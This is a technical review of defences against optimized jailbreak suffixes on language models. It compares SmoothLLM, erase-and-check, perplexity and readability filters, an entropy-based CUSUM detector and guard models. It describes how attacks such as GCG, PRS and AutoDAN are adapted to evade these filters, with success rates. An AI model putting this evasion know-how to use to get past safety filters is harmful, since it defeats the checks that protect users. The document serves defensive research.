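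With scattered replacements and more than six copies, GCG's attack success rate fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Even two copies, which require one extra query, cut it from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2 when q was 10. With two copies, an attack succeeds only if both answers are jailbreaks.

Heavier editing did not always lower the measured ASR. At high values of q, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and common judges count such a reply as a jailbreak because it isn't a refusal. Some apparent successes under heavy editing are therefore scoring errors.

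GCG cannot attack SmoothLLM directly because it needs gradients, which it cannot compute through random character edits. Robey and colleagues instead optimized suffixes against a differentiable substitute that randomizes tokens, then tested them on SmoothLLM. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes. This result is only moderately reassuring, because Carlini and colleagues had shown that failing to find a working input is poor evidence that none exists.

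### What the guarantee assumes

SmoothLLM comes with a mathematical guarantee, which rests on an assumption about the suffix. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails exactly when at least k of its characters have changed. Let α be the probability that one edited copy does not produce a jailbreak. Under this assumption, α is the probability that at least k changes fall inside the suffix, which depends only on k, the number of edits and the lengths of the prompt and suffix. The probability that the vote defeats the attack is then

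P(defence succeeds) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

Their average attack prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Replacing 10% of the characters means 16 edits, and on average about nine of them land in the suffix. If the attack fails once k = 8 suffix characters are replaced, a single randomly edited copy defeats it with probability α of about 78%, and a vote among ten copies defeats it about 99% of the time. Voting helps because α is above one half. If α were below one half, adding copies would eventually make the defence worse.

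Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption and found that it rarely holds. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, the ASR fell smoothly as they changed more characters and did not drop to zero at any particular k. Their fitted curve for random replacements gives an ASR of about 21% after one change and 4% after six, and levels off slightly above 1%.

They therefore allow a small probability, written ε, that the attack survives k or more changes. With ε at 5%, the guarantee in the example above falls only from about 99% to 98%. But an operator has to estimate ε from known attacks on a particular model, so the result provides little evidence about new kinds of attack. The estimate is also an average, so 5% could mean that every suffix survives 5% of edits, in which case voting works well, or that one suffix in twenty survives almost any edit, in which case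 ten copies would be no better than one against that suffix.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for any defence that alters copies of a prompt and takes a vote. This result is also conditional. The theorem guarantees 95% success with ten copies only if each altered copy draws a refusal at least 89% of the time, and that rate has to be measured.

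### Erasing the suffix

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents another defence, erase-and-check, whose guarantee doesn't depend on how fragile the suffix is. It removes up to d tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time. A safety filter, a separate model that labels text harmful or safe, checks the full prompt and every shortened version. If it labels any of them harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

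Suppose an attacker adds a suffix of 12 tokens and d is 20. After 12 removals, only the original request remains. If the filter recognizes that request as harmful, the attack fails, no matter how the attacker found the suffix or what it contained, even if it was fluent text. The detection rate on plain harmful requests is therefore a lower limit on the detection rate under attack. On AdvBench requests, that limit was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the purpose.

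The guarantee covers only added text. It doesn't apply if the suffix is longer than d tokens or if the attacker rewords the request so that the filter no longer recognizes it. Protecting against text added in other places requires many more checks. With d at 20, the suffix version needs 21 checks. If the attacker may insert one block of tokens anywhere in a 50-token prompt, the number rises to around a thousand. If the added tokens may be scattered, the filter would have to check about 10¹⁴ combinations. Kumar and colleagues also tested a faster version that checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It caught more than 90% of GCG attacks but doesn't provide the guarantee.

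Repeated checking also creates more chances for a false alarm. "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless, but a filter may flag "How do I kill a". Kumar and colleagues included shortened versions of safe prompts in their classifier's training data to reduce this problem. With up to 20 tokens erased, the system passed 98% of safe prompts with that classifier and 97% with Llama 2. However, they had generated the safe prompts themselves, and the results were far worse in a later comparison on other instructions.

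### The cost on ordinary instructions

Lin and colleagues compared several of these defences on the same attacks and instructions. To measure helpfulness, they used 541 instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as writing only in lower-case letters. One of the defences was semantic smoothing, which *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposed to remedy the damage that character edits do. It keeps the vote but replaces the random edits with changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases, summaries and translations. Lin and colleagues' own defence makes random edits first, then rewrites each damaged copy into normal text.

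| Defence | Vicuna: ASR of GCG | Vicuna: instructions followed | Qwen2.5: ASR of GCG | Qwen2.5: instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 61.6% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 34.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 19.8% | 12.0% | 31.3% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.2% | 35.4% | 2.4% | 56.2% |
| Edit, then rewrite | 0% | 36.7% | 1.0% | 58.0% |

SmoothLLM and erase-and-check each cut the models' successes by nearly half. SmoothLLM answers a copy of the prompt with random errors in it, even when the prompt is harmless, and an error in a word like "lower-case" can spoil the task. Robey and colleagues reported a smaller loss on multiple-choice questions about everyday physical situations, where editing 5% of the characters lowered Vicuna's accuracy from 77.4% to 71.9%. Errors probably do less harm to multiple-choice questions than to instructions with exact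 requirements. The loss under erase-and-check is harder to reconcile with the original results. If the system only accepts or rejects prompts, it must have rejected about half of the instructions that Vicuna would otherwise have followed, rather than the 2% or 3% in those results.

The two rewriting defences look much better in the table, where they use a small network trained to choose a suitable rewrite for each prompt. When semantic smoothing instead chose its rewrites at random, Vicuna followed only 25.2% of the instructions and the ASR was 7.4%. The voting defences also multiply the computing time. With the edit-and-rewrite defence, one copy took 0.7 seconds and ten took 7.7 seconds. Two copies took 1.6 seconds and stopped GCG almost as well as ten.

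Qwen2.5 is the newest of the four models in this comparison, and ordinary GCG suffixes already worked poorly on it. SmoothLLM stopped fewer than half of the attacks that did work. The surviving suffixes may have been harder to disrupt, but random edits can also weaken a model's refusals, and judges can mistake confused replies for compliance.

### Jailbreaks that do not depend on exact tokens

All of these methods except erase-and-check rely on the attack being brittle, and readable jailbreaks usually aren't. In tests by Lin and colleagues, PAIR, an automated attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, succeeded 98% of the time on undefended Vicuna. SmoothLLM reduced this to 52%, and the trained version of semantic smoothing reduced it to 22%. When PAIR attacked the defended models directly, its success rates rose to 60% and 28%. Erase-and-check did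 best, with rates of 6% in the first test and 12% under direct attack, probably because its filter evaluates the request itself, but it also rejected many harmless instructions.

Pratap and colleagues tested the defences on six recent open models with their collection of fluent, mostly handwritten jailbreaks. Four of the models refused every prompt without any defence. Averaged over all six, the attack success rate was 13.3% with no defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM, 16.0% with semantic smoothing, and 13.2% with erase-and-check, whether it erased up to 10% or up to 50% of the prompt. A role-play scenario has no separate suffix to remove, and a few misspellings don't change its meaning.

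The largest increase was on Microsoft's Phi-4, where SmoothLLM raised the ASR from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the errors weakened refusals that were already unreliable. That would fit what retokenization did to plain requests on Vicuna, but the evidence is weak. The researchers compared a defended model with an undefended one 30 times and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Some of the variation must also be chance, because Gemma 4's ASR rose from 0% to 5% with a perplexity filter, which can only block prompts.

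## Can an optimized suffix be made fluent enough to pass?

An attacker can make a suffix fluent enough to pass a perplexity filter, but in 2023 doing so usually made the suffix stop working. Search methods have since improved, and how often an attacker still succeeds now depends mostly on how many false alarms the filter's operator will accept.

### The first attempt

GCG minimizes only the NLL of the wanted reply. Jain and colleagues added a second term, which measures how improbable the suffix itself is:

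L = (1 − α) × L_reply + α × L_perplexity

At α = 0 the search is ordinary GCG, and at α = 1 it optimizes only for probable text. The researchers tested several values of α on 100 AdvBench requests.

As α rose, the suffixes stopped working before they could reliably pass the windowed filter. At a small α, nearly all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At that α, the attack already succeeded only about as often as a harmful request with no suffix, and at larger values it succeeded even less often.

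Cutting the suffix from 20 tokens to ten raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 32% to 52% and the share of prompts passing the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. If passing and succeeding were independent, about 17% of ten-token attempts would do both. Plain requests, which always passed the filter, did roughly as well, with success rates of 5% on Vicuna and 31% on Guanaco.

Making a suffix fluent conflicts with making it effective because so few suffixes are fluent. At each position, a language model assigns high probability to only a small part of its vocabulary, so most replacements that make the target reply more likely also make the suffix less probable. GCG also replaces one token at a time. Getting from one fluent sentence to another usually takes several replacements, and the versions in between are less fluent than either, so the search can easily get stuck. An image attacker can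 avoid notice much more easily, by making slight changes to many thousands of pixel values.

Jain and colleagues attributed the result to weak text optimizers and warned that this "may rapidly change in the future". A much better optimizer, they wrote, would make the situation more like that of image classifiers, where attackers routinely break such defences. The conflict still seemed to hold for well-aligned models in 2024. *Don't Say No* (2024), which presents another optimized attack, repeats their conclusion for the Llama 2 family and reports a large perplexity gap between optimized prompts and normal text.

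If the filter scores only the whole prompt, the attacker doesn't need a fluent suffix, because ordinary text can dilute a gibberish one. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, showed this on a harmless stand-in task, training three models never to write the word "purple" and then trying to make them write it. With a perplexity filter in place, every plain GCG suffix failed. Once the researchers added ordinary text to the prompts, the defence held in only 0%, 7% and 24% of attempts on the three models.

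Almost all the diluted prompts had a lower perplexity than any prompt without a suffix. Kim and colleagues conclude that no classifier based on perplexity and length could stop the attack. That is slightly overstated, since a filter can also flag long prompts with unusually low perplexity, as one of NVIDIA's checks does. The attacker could then switch to less predictable padding. But the suffix was still gibberish, so a windowed filter should find it.

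### Searching among fluent text

Several newer attacks build fluency into the search. AutoDAN writes a suffix from left to right, choosing each token to make the harmful reply more likely and keep the text readable. BEAST uses beam search, which extends several candidate suffixes in parallel and keeps the most promising. AdvPrompter uses a smaller language model trained to write suffixes. A second attack, also called AutoDAN, uses a genetic algorithm that recombines the most successful prompts.

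Writing the suffix from left to right avoids one of GCG's difficulties, which is having to pass through a broken sentence to reach a better one. Each new token only has to fit the text before it.

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* measures how well perplexity separates these attacks from harmless prompts, using 1,012 of each. The attacks were made with GCG, BEAST, AdvPrompter and both kinds of AutoDAN. On six open models, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51, which is no better than chance.

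The researchers built the benchmark to produce this result. They measured the perplexities of attacks from the suffix-writing methods AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST and sorted them into 70 ranges. They then drew harmless prompts from a set of questions in many languages and a set of varied instructions, so that each range held about the same share of the harmless prompts as of the attacks. Because the two groups' perplexities had the same distribution, no threshold could separate them.

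An operator therefore can't use the AUROC to predict how well a perplexity filter would do on real traffic, where harmless prompts may be more or less surprising than those in the benchmark. Because the researchers could find harmless prompts to match the fluent attacks, the attacks do fall within the range of things people really write. The matching also makes the benchmark a fair test for detectors that use another signal, such as the change-point detector the researchers built it to test.

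Windowed perplexity did much better on the same prompts, with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.91 at the best window size for each model. Many of the attacks must therefore contain short surprising stretches that averaging over the whole prompt hides. The best window was a single token on two of the models and 10 or 15 tokens on the others, so an operator would have to tune the size for each model.

Some suffixes are far more fluent than GCG's. *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) builds suffixes from tokens and phrases to which the model already assigns high probability. It reports a median suffix perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG. These medians come from only five of the paper's own suffixes and three of GCG's, but the gap is so wide that the small sample hardly matters. Some of the paper's other suffixes had perplexities of 720 and 3,086.

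They also tested both attacks against a whole-prompt filter using Alon and Kamfonas's simple threshold of 1,000. They tried eight suffixes per request and counted a success if any worked. Averaged over 13 models, the filter cut GCG's success rate from 64.7% to 1.0%, but Li and Liu's only from 76.9% to 76.0%.

A third attack in the comparison used random characters and had a perplexity of 871. The filter also barely affected this attack, lowering its success rate from 54.4% to 52.7%, so passing the filter is weak evidence that a suffix is fluent. Li and Liu point out that a defender who scored only the suffix and used a lower threshold might catch more of their attacks.

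### Attacks adapted to a fixed filter

Researchers often test fluent attacks with different scoring models and thresholds, which makes their results hard to compare. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the same filter for every attack and counting a jailbreak only if its prompt passes.

Their filter uses a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. The model is a table of how often each pair of tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text:

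P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs)

The researchers add one to every count so that a pair missing from the data doesn't get a probability of zero. The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt and computes the perplexity of the seven pairs inside it. It rejects the prompt if any window's perplexity exceeds 38,276, a threshold set so that 99.9% of windows of real text fall below it. The threshold is so high because it's hard to predict a token from only the one before it, so even ordinary text can have high perplexity. The filter also passed 99.9% of the prompts in a separate collection of instructions. It needs only table lookups, gives the same score whichever model is under attack, and shows which pairs of tokens caused a rejection.

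The table is built from mostly English text, and the filter makes more errors in some other languages. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests, the filter rejected 29% of them in German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish, but only 0.3% in English and none in Chinese. None of these requests had a suffix, so the rejections were false alarms, and a service with German or Finnish users could not use this threshold.

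They then adapted five attacks by letting each search keep only text that passes the filter. One of them, PRS, places the request in a ready-made template and improves a suffix by random token replacements. The AutoDAN in this test is the genetic one. The average ASRs on ten models were:

| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
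| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The filter stopped PRS and GCG almost completely until the researchers adapted them, and then both recovered most of their success. Even with the filter, the adapted versions outperformed the three attacks designed to produce natural text. The template probably explains some of PRS's lead, but GCG came second without one.

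This looks very different from the 2023 result, probably partly because the researchers imposed fluency differently. Jain and colleagues used a weighted sum, so the search could keep improving its score by lowering perplexity further than the filter required, at the expense of the attack. Under a pass-or-fail rule, lowering perplexity further doesn't improve the score once the text passes, so the search can optimize for the reply the attacker wants.

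The results also depend on the filter's threshold. Jain and colleagues' windowed filter flagged 8.9% of ordinary instructions, about ninety times the rate that Boreiko and colleagues allowed. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened their filter to admit only 95% of real text, PRS could hardly exceed an ASR of 25% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. A strict filter can therefore stop most of these attacks on at least one model, but few services would accept so many false alarms. The share of harmless prompts rejected could be well above 5%, because a single unusual window is enough to reject a prompt.

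The researchers also measured how much computation the attacker needed, using PRS on 50 requests to the same Llama 2 model. They compared the bigram filter with a windowed filter that, like Jain and colleagues', uses Llama 2's own perplexity, and set both to admit 99.9% of ordinary instructions.

| Filter | ASR | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1 |
| Bigram, windowed | 62% | 1.5 times |
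| Llama 2 perplexity, windowed | 62% | 7 times |

The two filters were equally hard to beat, but attacking the second took more computation because scoring each candidate suffix requires running a language model. Boreiko and colleagues argue that this extra computation gives a false sense of security, since a defence can look robust when the attack has only run out of computing time. Jain and colleagues had taken nearly the opposite view, that a defence is valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attacker needs.

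In this case, the attack requires too little computation for that requirement alone to protect the defender. The median attack on the Llama 2 filter took about 2 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, or roughly half an hour on one A100, a data-centre processor from 2020, running at 40% of its peak speed.

### Low perplexity does not mean readable

The adapted PRS suffixes pass the bigram filter but are still nonsense. Their median bigram perplexity was 36,045, just under the threshold, while their median perplexity under Llama 2 was 56,338. Guessing uniformly at random from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000, so Llama 2 predicted these suffixes worse than random guessing would. Most neighbouring tokens in the suffixes occur together somewhere in real text, which is all the bigram model measures, but the pairs don't form sentences.

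Perplexity from a full language model is a better but still unreliable guide to readability, because it measures only how predictable the text is to a particular model, and text can be predictable without making sense. Researchers still often use it to measure readability, and the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as a measure of a jailbreak prompt's "readability and fluency".

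Repetition is the clearest example. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used a large version of GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles. The mean was 412. Repeating the last ten tokens of each passage 12 times made the writing plainly worse, but the mean fell below 5. A few passages with very high perplexity inflate the first mean, but with that much repetition, perplexity did not rise for a single passage.

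Repetition can lower a suffix's perplexity because a language model soon assigns high probability to a repeated phrase. Suppose a ten-token string of gibberish has an NLL of 10 per token the first time and 0.1 in each of nine repeats. The mean NLL over all 100 tokens is (100 + 9)/100, or 1.09, and the perplexity is about 3, lower than that of most good prose. A windowed filter would still catch the first copy, which has a perplexity of about 22,000. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) encountered the same problem when evaluating text generated after changes to a model's internal states. Highly repetitive answers could have low perplexity even when they were incoherent, so the paper gave the perplexity results little weight.

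Readable text can also score badly. Wang and colleagues found that removing only the final punctuation mark raised the mean perplexity of their passages from 169 to 280, a change few readers would notice. (The first figure differs from the 412 above because they selected the passages differently.)

There are also other ways to lower a suffix's perplexity without making it readable. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) describes an attack whose suffixes are as meaningless as GCG's but have lower perplexity, because they consist largely of formatting-related tokens. The attack's developers were not trying to make the suffixes stealthy.

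For a filter's purposes, a suffix is fluent if its perplexity is in the range of ordinary prompts. Some fluent suffixes read like natural sentences, but others would puzzle readers. A suffix with low perplexity may therefore get past a filter but still be noticed by the recipient of an email that contains it.

### Jailbreaks that were fluent from the start

Some attackers don't need to optimize for fluency, because their prompts persuade the model through their meaning. The August 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues used prompts of this kind, such as role-play scenarios and hypothetical stories. A perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, although the model gave the harmful answer in 346 of them (11.5%).

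The 346 successes count some prompts more than once. The researchers ran 100 prompts on six models and scored the results at five thresholds, so the same prompt can appear up to 30 times. The audit also did not test optimized suffixes, and nobody had adapted its prompts to the detector.

Lowering the threshold would not have helped much, because the jailbreaks' perplexity was at or below the range of harmless prompts. Any threshold low enough to catch them would also have rejected most messages from ordinary users. A separate rule in the filter, based on token ratios, blocked 803 of the records, but without any perplexity signal.

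Such prompts are easy to copy and take no computing time, but they work only on some models. Without a defence, all 80 successes in the audit's 600 conversations were against Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 4.1, so an attacker would have needed something stronger against the other four models, even without a perplexity filter.

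## What can still catch a fluent suffix?

A suffix that passes a perplexity filter may still be detectable. The model's predictions can become less certain where the suffix begins and stay that way. The text may be nonsense to a reader even though its tokens are probable. The harmful request usually appears in plain English before the suffix, where a second model can recognize it. Detectors based on these clues catch many suffixes that perplexity filters miss. But attackers who optimized against a readability filter or a guard model got far more text through, and the researchers who proposed monitoring the model's uncertainty did not test their method against such an attack.

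### Adding up small changes

Mohammed Alshaalan and Miguel Rodrigues built the perplexity-matched benchmark described earlier to test their own detector, which they present in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. The detector treats a prompt as a series of measurements and looks for a point where they shift, which statisticians call change-point detection.

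The measurement is next-token entropy. If p(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

If the model gives 20 tokens equal probability and the rest none, H is log 20, or about 3. If it gives one token nearly all the probability, H is close to 0. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is before the next token appears, so unlike the NLL, it doesn't depend on which token that is.

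Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest why a fluent suffix might raise entropy. The search must find tokens that are plausible and also make the harmful reply more likely, and it has more plausible tokens to choose from where entropy is high. They do not test this intuition.

What counts as high entropy depends on the model and the application, so the detector takes its baseline from the system prompt, which stays the same for every user. From the entropies at the system prompt's tokens, it computes

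μ = median(H)

σ = 1.4826 × median(|H − μ|)

The median in the second line is the median absolute deviation. The factor 1.4826 makes σ equal to the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The detector then standardizes the entropy H at each of the user's tokens as Z = (H − μ)/σ.

Medians keep a few extreme tokens from distorting the baseline. Suppose the system prompt had five tokens, with entropies of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9. The median is 2 and σ is about 1.5, so a user token with an entropy of 5 has a Z of about 2. With the mean and standard deviation, Z would be only about 0.5, because the 9 inflates both.

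Finally, the detector keeps a running sum, which starts at 0:

W = max(0, previous W + Z − k)

The test, known as CUSUM, raises an alarm when the sum W reaches a threshold h. E. S. Page published it in 1954. The slack constant k makes W less sensitive to small rises in entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use k = 0 in their main experiments.

For example, take k = 0, a threshold of 5, and a prompt whose first four tokens fluctuate around the baseline before the entropy rises:

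| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| W | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

The alarm comes at token 8. To estimate where the suffix began, the detector goes back to the last token at which W was 0, token 4, and takes the next one. This gives token 5, which is correct.

The running sum can separate prompts that a window would rank incorrectly. Suppose a harmless prompt contains three odd tokens with a Z of 5 each, and an attack has a 30-token suffix with a Z of 1.5 throughout. A detector that used only the highest value would rate the harmless prompt as more suspicious. The running sum reaches about 15 on the harmless prompt and 45 on the attack.

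This method needs time to accumulate evidence. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a representative threshold was 43.9, so a 20-token suffix would need an average Z of about 2.2 to be detected. The sum also increases only when entropy rises. A suffix made of repeated phrases, which the model predicts with growing confidence, would probably lower the sum.

Long harmless prompts could also cause false alarms. With k = 0, only chance brings the sum back down on ordinary text. If the Z values were independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest W would grow with the square root of the prompt's length, averaging roughly 13 over 100 tokens and 43 over 1,200. Real entropies are not independent, so these figures are only a guide, but an operator whose users paste in long documents should first check how often those documents cause false alarms.

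### How well the running sum works

The benchmark contains 1,012 attacks: 312 from AdvPrompter, 100 from BEAST, and 200 each from GCG and the two methods called AutoDAN. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose each threshold using four-fifths of the attacks and harmless prompts and measured performance on the remaining fifth, rotating through five splits.

They mainly report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that the detector flags).

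F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When half the prompts are attacks, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. That is also what whole-prompt perplexity scored on all six models, so 0.67 is the right starting point for reading these results:

| Model | F1: best windowed filter | F1: running sum | AUROC: best windowed filter | AUROC: running sum |
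|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The advantage is clearest on the Llama models. On Vicuna 7B, the two methods nearly tie on F1, and the windowed filter has a higher AUROC. Scores also varied considerably across the five splits. On Vicuna 13B, the running sum's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.11, far more than its lead of 0.03.

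On Llama 2 7B, the running-sum detector had an F1 of 0.82, and 79.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. Together, these figures imply that it caught about 84% of attacks and flagged about 22% of harmless prompts. The same calculation for the best windowed filter gives about 83% of attacks and 42% of harmless prompts. The running sum therefore raised about half as many false alarms, but still far too many for a service to block prompts based on it alone. Real traffic may be easier to classify than this matched benchmark.

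The 79.6% figure also describes where the running sum's alarms occurred, since every alarm on an attack prompt fell inside the suffix. For the windowed filters, between 17% and 46% of triggers fell entirely inside the suffix. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, because a 20-token window that overlaps the boundary is counted separately even if it covers most of the suffix. A one-token window is a fairer comparison, and about 76% of its triggers on attack prompts fell only inside the suffix. The running sum may also have benefited from short requests. For the sum to reach 43.9 within a 14-token request, Z would have to average more than 3, so an early alarm was very unlikely. A longer request would give the sum more time to reach the threshold before the suffix began.

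### Is entropy the right signal?

To find out what produced the improvement, Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran both methods on both signals, using Llama 2 7B. The F1 scores were:

| Method | NLL | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum | 0.874 | 0.818 |
| Single highest token | 0.734 | 0.699 |

Using the running sum instead of the highest token raised F1 by 0.14 for NLL and 0.12 for entropy. With the running sum, F1 was 0.06 higher for NLL than for entropy. Most of the gain therefore came from accumulation. The NLL, which perplexity filters already use, contained enough information to find many fluent suffixes, but the older filters lost much of it by looking at only one window at a time.

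The researchers write that they kept entropy for their other experiments because it allows a baseline from the system prompt, while NLL does not. This is hard to follow, since the model also assigns an NLL to every token of the system prompt. An operator choosing between the two has good reason to try NLL first.

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) also found that entropy trends across a prompt separated harmful from harmless prompts better than average entropy did. The researchers calculated entropy inside the model by applying its final prediction step to the output of earlier layers, and the advantage of trends was clearest in the middle layers. Entropy tended to fall over a harmful prompt on Llama and Qwen but rise on Gemma, so a detector that looks only for rising entropy would miss the falling trend.

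The two results don't directly conflict, because Nikolenko and colleagues used lists of harmful requests, not optimized suffixes. The separation was also weaker when the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones in style, so some of the signal may reflect how people write test questions. Nikolenko and colleagues present the trend as a diagnostic finding, not a finished detector.

### New kinds of attack and unusual harmless text

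Alshaalan and Rodrigues show results for each attack family mainly in graphs. With GCG, the running sum climbs steeply as soon as the suffix begins. With AutoDAN and AdvPrompter, it climbs more slowly and the curves vary more from prompt to prompt, as one would expect if the fluent suffixes raise entropy only slightly at each token.

They also left out one attack family at a time, set the threshold using the others, and tested it on the missing family. In versions of this test with three, four and five families, the running sum had mean F1 scores of 0.49, 0.45 and 0.47. The best windowed filters scored 0.51, 0.47 and 0.48.

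These scores are far below 0.82 partly because each test sets one family against all the harmless prompts, which lowers precision. With 200 attacks instead of 1,012, a detector that caught 84% of attacks and flagged 22% of harmless prompts would have an F1 of only about 0.57. It is more worrying that the running sum lost its advantage, although the comparison put it at a disadvantage because the researchers picked the best window for each test after seeing the results, which no operator could do. The methods' AUROCs remained comparable, so the difficulty may lie partly in setting a threshold for an unfamiliar attack.

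Lowering k to −0.5 gave the running sum a small lead in these tests and raised its F1 on all six models in the main benchmark, to between 0.81 and 0.86. A negative slack adds to the sum at every token, even on ordinary text, which would make false alarms on long harmless prompts more likely. Raising k to 0.5 had the opposite effect, and the running sum then did worse than the windowed filter on both Vicuna models.

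The running sum worked better than windowed filters on harmless text with high perplexity. When the researchers replaced the harmless prompts with ones whose perplexity was about three times as high, the running sum's average F1 rose slightly, from 0.81 to 0.82, while the best windowed filters' average fell from 0.77 to 0.74. In a smaller, similar test, a 15-token window flagged 99% of harmless prompts and the running sum flagged 18%. The researchers reset the thresholds for each mix of prompts, which an operator could do only after noticing that the traffic had changed. They also left Swahili and Finnish out of the smaller test because the tokenizer splits those languages in extreme ways. A long Finnish question might well look like a lasting shift from an English system prompt.

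The most important missing test is an attack on the detector itself. Some of the GCG suffixes in the benchmark were also optimized to evade Llama Guard, a guard model, but none were optimized to keep the running sum low. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers may try to minimize the shift in entropy. An attacker with the model and the system prompt can score any candidate suffix and discard those that would set off the alarm, much as Boreiko and colleagues' adapted attacks did with the bigram filter.

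The study also leaves out attacks placed before the request or hidden in documents an assistant retrieves. An operator needs the model's token probabilities to run the detector, but some commercial services return only text.

### Asking a model whether the text is readable

Low perplexity doesn't guarantee readable text, so a defender can check readability directly. In *Adversarial Decoding*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024) had GPT-4o rate the readability of texts from 0 to 5. To catch 80% of the jailbreak texts from BEAST, a filter based on these ratings had to reject 5% of ordinary prompts, while a perplexity filter had to reject 99%.

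Zhang and colleagues then wrote an attack that includes readability in its search, using Llama 3.1 8B to judge each candidate. To catch 80% of the attack's texts, the GPT-4o filter had to reject 25% of ordinary prompts. For adversarial documents meant for a search system to retrieve, the figure was 63%, compared with 0% for BEAST's.

The search never used GPT-4o, so an attacker doesn't need access to the filter to weaken it. The two models' scores probably agree because both reflect something people recognize. Three student volunteers rated texts produced at different levels of the search's readability score. Their average rating rose from 1.55 at the lowest level to 4.22 at the highest, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.30 to 3.55.

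Even against BEAST, a filter that misses one attack in five and rejects one ordinary prompt in twenty would annoy many users. People also paste error messages and tables of numbers into chatbots, and these might get readability scores similar to those of a suffix. The filter would not catch a well-written role-play jailbreak.

### Asking a model whether the request is harmful

A guard model classifies whether a prompt breaks a safety policy. Llama Guard, for example, is a version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned to label its input "safe" or "unsafe". A guard can flag a harmful request regardless of the suffix's perplexity. But the guard is also a neural network, and the suffix is part of its input, so the suffix can change its output.

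Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested two versions of Llama Guard on a separate stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 724, or 4.2%, were suffix attacks. The first version had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.85, and the second had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.67. These figures imply that the two versions flagged about 1.1% and 0.7% of the harmless prompts, respectively. The suffixes aimed at Llama Guard lowered its recall, so it would probably catch a larger share of attacks that were not aimed at it.

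Guards differ widely. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared several on the same attacks against Llama 3 8B, with 100 harmful requests per attack. Besides Llama Guard, they tested WildGuard, an open moderation model, and GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The AutoDAN in this test is the genetic one. The shares of attack prompts that passed each check were:

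| Check on the prompt | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 62% | 100% |
| Llama Guard | 39% | 48% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% |
| GuardReasoner | 0% | 1% |

Many of the prompts that passed were harmless in practice, since only 13% of the GCG prompts and 2% of the AutoDAN prompts worked on this model without a guard. The table still shows that a good guard can recognize nearly all of these requests despite the suffix.

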